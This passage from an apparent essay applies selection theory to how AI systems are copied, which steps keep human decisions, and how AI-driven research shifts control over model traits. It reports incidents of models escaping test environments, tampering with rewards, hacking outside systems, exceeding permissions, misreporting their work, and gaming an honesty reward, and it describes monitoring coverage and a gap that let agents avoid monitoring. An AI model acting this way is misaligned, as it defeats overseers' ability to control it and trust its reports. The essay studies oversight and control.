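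*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) makes the same point about a family of such calculations. The split is pure algebra, and it supports causal conclusions only after somebody chooses what to hold fixed. Economists use this algebra to divide a wage gap between two groups into a part due to different levels of education and a part due to different pay for the same education. They often care more about the second part, because it may reveal discrimination.

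The contributions need not add up to the total, either. When developers retrain one in nine carriers, the carriers' share stays at 50%. Without retraining, it would have risen by 6.25 points. With retraining but equal copying for everyone, it would have fallen by about 5.6 points. So retraining lowered the share by 6.25 points and selection raised it by about 5.6, which don't cancel even though the actual change was zero. They differ because selection increased the number of carriers, so retraining one in nine converted more of them.

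Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, rejects this way of assigning causes. He argues that Okasha and Otsuka overlook hidden common causes, and he prefers to ask how much the result would change if one quantity changed slightly. In AI, capability could be a hidden common cause, since more capable models might be both better at flattery and more popular. Glymour's measure seems better suited to a company considering a small change to its release policy, while imagining a cause removed entirely is closer to what a ban would do. Both methods need better data to account for a hidden common cause.

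### Developers who copy whatever users buy

The test is weakest when a company does all the copying itself but chooses what to copy based on user demand. Suppose users want 1.8 copies of each instance with the trait and 1.4 of each without it, and the company starts exactly that many. The share rises from 50% to 56.25%, just as it did with large outside channels. But the calculation takes into account only who made each copy, not what they were responding to, so o is now zero and the whole increase counts as developer selection.

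In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In this case the company controls reproduction, but the pressure comes from customers, whom Boudry and Friederich identify as the main selecting force in markets. Neither the company nor its customers caused a separate percentage of the increase in the trait's share, because customers' preferences affect the share only through the company's decisions, and the company's policy of following demand has this effect only because customers prefer the trait. Okasha and Otsuka find the same structure in ordinary breeding, where the result is the strength of selection multiplied by the heritability of the trait. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask which contributed more.

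One way to tell selection from design is to ask whether the company could have chosen otherwise. If a company says it wants less of a trait but its own copying keeps spreading that trait, then either the stated aim isn't the real one or something is constraining the company. Its release records could help show which. If it has several times held back a version that users preferred and still kept its business, it evidently has a choice. If it has never done so, the record is harder to interpret, since users and developers may have liked the same versions.

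An experiment would be more informative. The company could give a random tenth of its customers a version without the trait for several months and count how many leave. If few do, the company can remove the trait, and keeping it is a decision. If a large fraction go to competitors, the company still controls what gets copied, but would lose too many customers by using that control to remove the trait. That result would hold only while competitors kept the trait. As with the five firms whose assistants all came to flatter, the industry can be able to choose otherwise under a common rule even when no company could do so alone.

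### Forces that cancel or agree

A trait that has stopped changing may still be under strong selection in opposite directions. Groen Kennisnet's *13.4 Selection limits* describes an experiment in which breeders selected the lightest chickens in every generation. The birds became steadily lighter for about 25 generations and then stopped, although the breeders kept selecting. The page gives this as a case of natural selection working against the breeders. It adds that a population can also stop responding because it has run out of genetic variation, so a plateau alone doesn't prove that an opposing force exists.

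When outside selection and developers favor the same trait, nobody has much reason to check which is causing it to spread. Suppose the developers in the worked example liked the trait and made 1.2 copies of each instance with it and 0.8 of each without, while the large outside channels stayed the same. The trait's share would rise from 50% to 68.75% in one cycle, and the developers would probably credit their own copying. If they then swapped the two rates, the share would still rise, to 73.9% after the next cycle.

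## Which steps in copying AI systems still need a human decision

Developers can select among AI systems only where they can stop some of the copying. A company that wants fewer copies of a flattering assistant needs a step where somebody can refuse to make them. A system's replication loop is the series of steps that give it more instances or descendants, and a gate is a step that cannot proceed without a human decision. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, the loop starts with the purchase of chips and ends when the developer switches the model off. People still have a say throughout, approving each case at some steps and relying at others on a rule they approved long ago.

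### From buying chips to switching off

Executives arrange for chips and electricity months or years before they have a model to run, and utilities and local authorities can refuse to connect a new data centre. These decisions limit how many copies can exist but do not yet determine which variants will be copied.

The choice of data and objectives directly affects traits. In reinforcement learning (RL), the reward-based part of post-training, each task runs in an environment, which is software that sets the problem and scores the result. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors review the company's environments and a person judges the ones they flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and, in that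 time, flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human review didn't always help, because reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms and the flawed environments stayed in training.

Anthropic tested the effect of such environments by training a model on 80 real ones in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models did anything as severe. Ordinary training would mix the bad environments with many good ones, so the experiment exaggerates the effect of a few mistaken approvals. But it does show that a person who mistakenly approves a bad environment may also be approving a heritable trait.

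During training, people rely partly on alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

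Senior people decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that depend on it. These people rely on evaluations, which can miss serious problems. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

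OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage from external deployment, with its own tests and monitoring. Staff may therefore be running many copies of a model before its release, when the public cannot use it.

Once a model is on sale, software starts most of the instances. Engineers might write a rule that adds an instance whenever the existing ones are 80% busy, up to some maximum. If a million people log on at once, thousands of instances start without anyone approving each one. Engineers still choose the maximum, but if the company offers two versions under the same rule, the one that people use more gets more copies.

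| Step | Who decides | Case by case or standing rule | What would remove the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining chips and power | Executives, chip suppliers, cloud companies, utilities | Case by case for data centres; often account limits for rented chips | Agents that rent computing with their own money |
| Choosing data and objectives | Researchers and reviewers | Automated review, with people judging what it flags | AI systems that write and approve the training tasks |
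| Training | Research leaders and safety staff | Case by case for large runs; standing rules for alarms | AI systems that can start training runs themselves |
| Evaluation | Developers' staff and outside testers | Case by case, with much automated testing | Leaving the verdict to other AI systems |
| Release | Senior executives, with some board oversight | Case by case | Theft of the weights, or agents that deploy themselves |
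| Starting instances | Engineers set limits; customers' requests trigger copies | Mostly standing rules | Agents that start copies on servers the developer does not control |
| Paying for instances | Customers, investors, company budget holders | Often automatic billing up to a limit | Agents that earn what they spend |
| Updating | Developers, and downloaders of open-weight models | Case by case for new versions | Agents that rewrite their own weights, prompts or memory |
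| Retiring | The developer, or whoever hosts the model | Usually case by case | Published weights, or users with the power to block a retirement |

The standing rules in the table differ in what happens when people are too busy to oversee the work. OpenAI's rule requires staff to stop the work if they cannot investigate an alarm, while software under a scaling rule keeps making copies up to the limit even if nobody is paying attention. A step handed over to a rule can therefore still protect people, provided that the work stops by default.

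Rana and Singh propose thresholds that would keep a human decision in several of these steps. No agent could obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke any variant. Developers would also keep lineage records of prompts, memory, tools, merged models and other parts that can pass on traits. Rana and Singh also want assessors to look for selection by engagement and market performance, but none of their thresholds limits it. A company could meet every threshold while its executives released whichever version brought in the most revenue.

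### The training pauses of 2026

An approval step is easy to keep when refusing approval has no drawbacks, so decisions that delayed a product or left expensive chips idle are better evidence of how much control people have.

OpenAI made several such decisions after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It first suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards, and estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted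 the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post, *Path to Astra*.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. RL training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

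OpenAI disclosed the restart 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The delay was twice as long as the pause, so anyone who judges human control by company announcements may be relying on old information. A day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

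Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks that summer to install real-time monitoring and better isolate its tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August it had resumed most RL training, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

Some of Anthropic's decisions before the July incidents are harder to explain by embarrassment or the expense of carrying on, the reasons a sceptic could give for both companies' later pauses. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The freeze on RL environments followed in April. In a security drive that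 began the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. However, this account comes from Anthropic's own post, published when the company had strong reason to want to look careful.

The longest of these pauses lasted weeks. A large company loses money from a delay that long but probably not its market position, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work during the same summer. We can't tell from their records what either would do if safety required it to stop for a year while the other continued.

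### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI may have given up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help. The model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

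The Hungarian news report *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026) says that, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the new ChatGPT model fell short of the required standard for staying within its permissions. In tests it tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation, and it was more inclined to mislead people about what it had done. Origo traces the problem partly to OpenAI's improvement of the model, which was designed to work more independently and not to give up when it met an obstacle.

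That is some evidence, from only one case, that selecting for ability makes systems harder to control. The previous model is evidence against this, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra respected more safety restrictions overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Release records like this cancellation can help show whether a company is free to choose what it releases. OpenAI had a more capable model nearly ready and did not sell it. But the choice was easier because customers already had new models to use. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the news broke. An agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports its work might also have driven customers away, which would have given OpenAI a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold it back. A harder test would be whether a company held back a model that customers loved but that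 was dangerous to other people.

The cancellation also stopped only some of the copying. Customers won't run this variant, but OpenAI can still use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, and customers may one day run models descended from it. If the faults arose late in training, OpenAI could go back to the base and train again without them. If the base already had them, later models could inherit them, and evaluators would have to catch them again in each new model.

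### A pledge that depends on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, once gave the company a general rule about when to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

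Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which each company's best decision depends on what the others do. If one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue without strong ones, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the one that paused may lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

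Under the version in force from July 2026, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations involving "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

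The condition about the lead means that a competitor could end a pause by catching up. Suppose Anthropic stopped work on a model in March because it could not show that the model was safe, then resumed in June because a rival had announced one just as capable. People would have made both decisions after reading the evidence, but competition would have determined the outcome, and the safety problem would be no closer to a solution. As with the five firms whose assistants all came to flatter, checking for human approval would not reveal the problem. An inspector would have to ask whether the pause ended because the model was fixed or because a rival caught up.

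The old pledge may have been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay from the day of the announcement by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The essay accepts that readers could easily have taken the policy for a binding promise to pause even if others did not, and blames Anthropic for that impression.

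The new policy also allows more caution than it requires. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it might pause in other circumstances, and under the current text it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors already impose similar risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company, must approve it too. This involves more people in the decision when competition is likely to influence it, although they would face the same competitors.

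Anthropic's conduct since February has been more cautious than its written commitments. In the summer it paused training environments, and it did not say its policy required this. A company may therefore still pause after dropping a pledge to do so, but a few weeks of pausing cannot replace a pledge about what it would do while losing its lead.

### What outsiders can stop

A rule for all developers would ease this pressure. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers put safety before speed, from pacing across the field, which needs governments and industry to coordinate. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter asking for more pacing across the field. In August the company called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. The word "lawful" probably matters because competition law in many countries restricts agreements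 between rivals to limit what they produce. Anthropic repeated its support in its later assessment of the incidents, but OpenAI restarted training in October after its own tests and on its own timetable.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It has no legal force. An auditor might find that a company had ignored its own rules, but the accord gives nobody the power to hold back a model, so each company still decides when a safeguard has become too expensive.

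Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the European Union's AI Act to require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the law covers every company that sells in the EU, the Commission could make all of them correct the same dangerous fault.

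This power applies mainly at the step of the loop where a model reaches the market. The Act largely exempts research and testing before that point, and a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. A company that kept a model off the European market could still sell it elsewhere, or run thousands of instances in its own laboratories and use them to work on the next model.

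## When AI systems do the research that shapes the next model

In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Research involves many small decisions about data, scoring and experiments. These decisions can affect the next model's traits even if no outsider copies anything and executives approve every release.

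An agent that repairs a crashed training job takes over some labour, but one that decides how heavily a reward should penalise flattery also makes a choice about the next model's traits, perhaps without anyone noticing. Most published figures on automated research measure how much work AI does, so they are less informative about who makes these choices.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where a system identifies a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development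 at AL4, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no area at AL5.

Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Even a perfect rating would not show who makes the choices, since a supervisor at AL4 might examine every important decision or only the final result.

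The share of code written by AI depends even more on the definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at over 80% for May 2026, counting only production code that the company could attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. In January, the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said AI wrote all of his code, while a spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. None of these percentages measures who made the decisions, since AI can write every line of a function after an engineer has specified exactly what it should do.

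OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. However, over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI says people still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and have the final say on enlarging, halting or releasing a system.

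### Has the research sped up?

If each model arrives sooner, people have less time to examine it before it helps build the next one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating the pace of progress at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

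Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates overall progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without using AI.

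The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

Outsiders also can't check the most important part of the argument. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. His reason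 is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

Earlier estimates were lower. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi adds, so they were unlikely to be biased towards finding one.

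Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of the company's research progress. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The case against a doubling is therefore weaker than it was in the summer, although the low end of METR's range is still compatible with a modest speed-up.

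Employees' own estimates add little evidence. In a March poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and estimates in informal Slack polls in October were around twelve times. METR considers the October answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

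A doubling of research speed would not show who chooses the models' traits. A team could work twice as fast while still making every decision about traits, and it could also leave most of those decisions to software without getting any faster. According to METR, most of the acceleration comes from people using AI as a research assistant, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

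### What reviewers see, from data to results

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to write a million practice conversations in which a user states an opinion and an assistant responds. The researcher wants the assistant to agree with the user in half of them, but it agrees in 55%. Someone who reads 200 at random will find about 110 in which the assistant agrees, and a random sample of 200 from a balanced set would contain at least that many about 9% of the time. Each conversation may look reasonable on its own, so the researcher would notice the tilt only by counting agreement across the whole set, and may be looking for factual mistakes instead.

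Grading has a similar problem. A developer can write a grading guide, but a model has to apply it if there are too many answers for people to read. If the guide rewards politeness, the grading model has to either count an unnecessary apology as polite or not. It may count such apologies as polite in millions of answers, so that the habit of apologising spreads even though nobody wrote a rule favouring it. People typically see the average scores and perhaps a sample of graded answers. They are unlikely to find the unwritten rule unless they compare answers that differ only in the apology.

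The developer then needs a reward function, the code that turns an outcome into a score for training. A reviewer can read the code, but Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reviewers spent the same hours reading as before, they would have an eighth as much time for each line.

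An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. Anthropic estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so this improves on human review alone, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them. A badly chosen reward also need not involve a bug. A function that gives slightly more credit for long answers can run perfectly and pass every test.

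Agents have made some progress at picking experiments, too. Anthropic's researchers took 129 moments from real work sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model like this would be useful as a second opinion for someone who is stuck, but a poor replacement for a researcher who is doing well.

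OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. This is only limited reassurance that people still set the direction, because important decisions can be very short. An instruction to halve the weight on honesty and double the number of coding tasks takes one line, while the code to carry it out might take thousands. A supervisor who sees the experiments an agent ran may also never learn which ones it considered and dropped.

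An agent may choose which measurements to report and write the summary before a person reads the results. GPT-6.1 Astra was more inclined to mislead people about its work, which shows why a summary is a poor substitute for the underlying records. Even an honest agent can mislead if it tests thirty traits and reports only the five that its instructions mention.

Anthropic runs an automated check on every action its agents take before the action takes effect, and in August the check blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see at most about one in a million through this channel, though they read others in the course of their own work. Anthropic designed the monitoring to catch threats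 and harmful patterns of behaviour, so it may miss an agent that obeys every security rule but chooses an unwise reward.

### Automated alignment research

The same delegation can also strengthen developers' control over traits. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People will face a version of this problem if they have to train systems whose work they can't fully judge. A reliable way to teach such systems what their supervisors intend would help developers decide a model's traits even after the model had surpassed them.

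The project measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, which would be a score of 64.6 in this example. The agents recovered 97%, or a score of 79.4, in 800 hours of combined work that used about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

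The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the project resembled breeding, with agents producing the variation and people deciding what counted as success. The project is good evidence that agents can find ways to raise a score people care about, but weaker evidence about traits such as honesty, for which developers often have no set of correct answers to use as a ceiling for the score.

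Safety research seems to get a larger share of Anthropic's AI-directed computing than of its research computing overall. In one week in July, it received about 6% of all the computing the company used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion that AI systems directed. Anthropic calls both figures conservative. Computing is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on people, and the figures do not show whether developers could steer their models any better afterwards.

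### Who is choosing the traits?

People who delegate research to AI agents hand over only labour when their instructions settle the outcome, or when they can judge the outcome and reverse it. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe arrangements in which people still make the largest decisions. But many smaller decisions depend on details that no instruction covers and no reviewer reads, so the agents make them, whether or not anyone meant them to. Nobody has published a count of these decisions or measured their combined effect on a model's traits.

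The Price equation will not reveal this loss of control, because whatever a company copies counts as its developers' doing, even if no one there wanted the result. The process also differs from natural selection, because variants can spread for reasons other than their own success. It would be closer to natural selection if models tended to choose data and rewards that passed their own traits on to the models they helped train.

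A company could find out by recording the decisions that affect data, grading, rewards, experiments and the interpretation of results. Each entry would include what a person asked for, what the agent chose, which options it rejected, and whether anybody read the decision before it took effect or overruled it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the related question of whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps pace as that research speeds up.

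The number of overruled decisions would be hard to interpret alone. Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. Claude's work has probably improved, but the number could also fall if busy staff had stopped looking closely. To tell these explanations apart, the company would need to take a random sample of decisions that nobody had reviewed and ask researchers to make them again without seeing what Claude chose.

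Suppose agents make 10,000 such decisions a month, and people read 500 and overrule 25. The company gives 200 of the 9,500 unread decisions to researchers, who choose differently in 30 cases, or 15%. At that rate, people would have made about 1,400 of the month's unread decisions differently. The company should also give the same cases to a second group of researchers, because people disagree too. If the two groups differ in 12% of cases, most of the disagreement with the agents may be ordinary difference of opinion. But if the agents had picked the option likely to produce a more flattering model in 27 of the 30 disputed cases, and the researchers' own disagreements showed no similar pattern, control over that trait would have started to pass to the agents.

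## Agents that start subagents and train successors

The number of agents that an agent starts is a poor guide to whether it is reproducing. An agent working on a research question can start ten helpers that run on its own weights and shut them all down an hour later. It has made ten exact copies, but the population is the same as before. If it instead spends the hour changing one line in an instruction file that every later agent reads, it makes no copies, yet the change may last for years.

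Selection can act on agents that make other agents only if a new agent inherits a trait that distinguishes its maker from other agents, and can pass that trait on. Similarly, most cells in an animal's body divide many times, but the copies die with the animal, and only eggs and sperm carry its genes to the next generation. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) use a related test for agents that change themselves. They count a change only if it persists and alters the agent's later behaviour, which excludes an instruction that the agent follows once and drops. They add that evolution without human intervention is still an aspiration in this field.

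### From subagent to successor

How close an agent comes to reproducing depends on what it leaves behind.

| What the agent makes | What passes on | How faithfully | Who picks the parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary subagent | Weights and instructions, until the task ends | Weights exactly; instructions as the first agent words them | The agent that needs help, within limits set by people |
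| Notes or tools that others reuse | Text and code | Exactly if copied, loosely if summarised | Whoever or whatever decides which notes to keep and read |
| A rewritten version of its own scaffold | The old code plus an edit | Exactly, apart from the edit | In the best-known example, a formula written by people |
| A newly trained model | Weights from a base model; data and methods from the agent | Weights with changes; the agent's own traits loosely, if at all | People choose the base model, and the agent chooses the data |

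Temporary subagents are already routine. OpenAI lets a model delegate work to other agents in some of its training and evaluation tasks, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). A variant that starts fifty subagents for each task would dominate a count of instances made while it was working, but would disappear from a count made after it finished. Anyone applying the Price equation to such agents should therefore choose a cycle much longer than a task, to avoid counting a temporary increase in subagents as reproduction.

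A subagent has a more lasting effect if someone keeps its notes. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system called DataMaster, which tries different ways of preparing training data. It puts useful resources into a shared pool and records what it learned in a memory available to later attempts. An agent with entirely different weights could read the same memory, so a habit can spread even if the agent that started it is never copied.

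### An agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program, is a well-documented case of agents rewriting their scaffolds. Müller and his co-authors call it a small move towards the ecosystem scenario, and Boudry calls it breeding. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

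The experiment began with an archive containing one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, a formula picked a parent from the archive. The parent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its code to produce a child. Each child took a test of ten programming tasks, and the more promising children took longer tests of up to 200 tasks. Every child that ran and could still edit code joined the archive. The language model's weights stayed frozen, so the agents differed only in their scaffolds.

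The formula favoured parents with high scores but penalised those that already had many working children. In a simplified version that divides an agent's score by one plus its number of children, an agent that scores 50% and has four children is as likely to be picked as a childless agent that scores 10%. Natural selection does not penalise leaving many offspring. Zhang and colleagues included the penalty so that the program would explore neglected branches, and they gave every agent in the archive some chance of becoming a parent. This seems to have helped, because two ancestors of the best agent in one run had scored worse than their own parents.

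The best agents solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine that attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions of the program. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off, so inheriting better editing skills evidently helped agents produce further improvements. In the other, the program kept only the latest working version, so one bad change made later improvement harder.

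The improved scaffold also worked with a model that the program had not used during its search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the original scaffold scored 19%. A company that replaces a model but keeps the scaffold may therefore keep many of the old agent's traits. Zhang and colleagues measured only coding skill, but an unwanted habit written into the scaffold's code could presumably survive the change too.

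People wrote the tests and the formula for choosing parents, and the agents could not edit either. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and little access to the internet. The archive recorded every change, so the researchers could trace a fault to its origin and undo it. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that if the tests leave out safety, the process could amplify a fault from one generation to the next.

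Some other systems have looser limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Hyperagents* and *Gödel Agent* let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools in the middle of a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive a whole branch of descendants is, much as cattle breeders rate a bull by his daughters' milk. An agent that changes how it makes variants still isn't choosing which of them become parents. To do that, it would have to control the formula for picking parents or the tests that feed into it.

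### Agents that train other models

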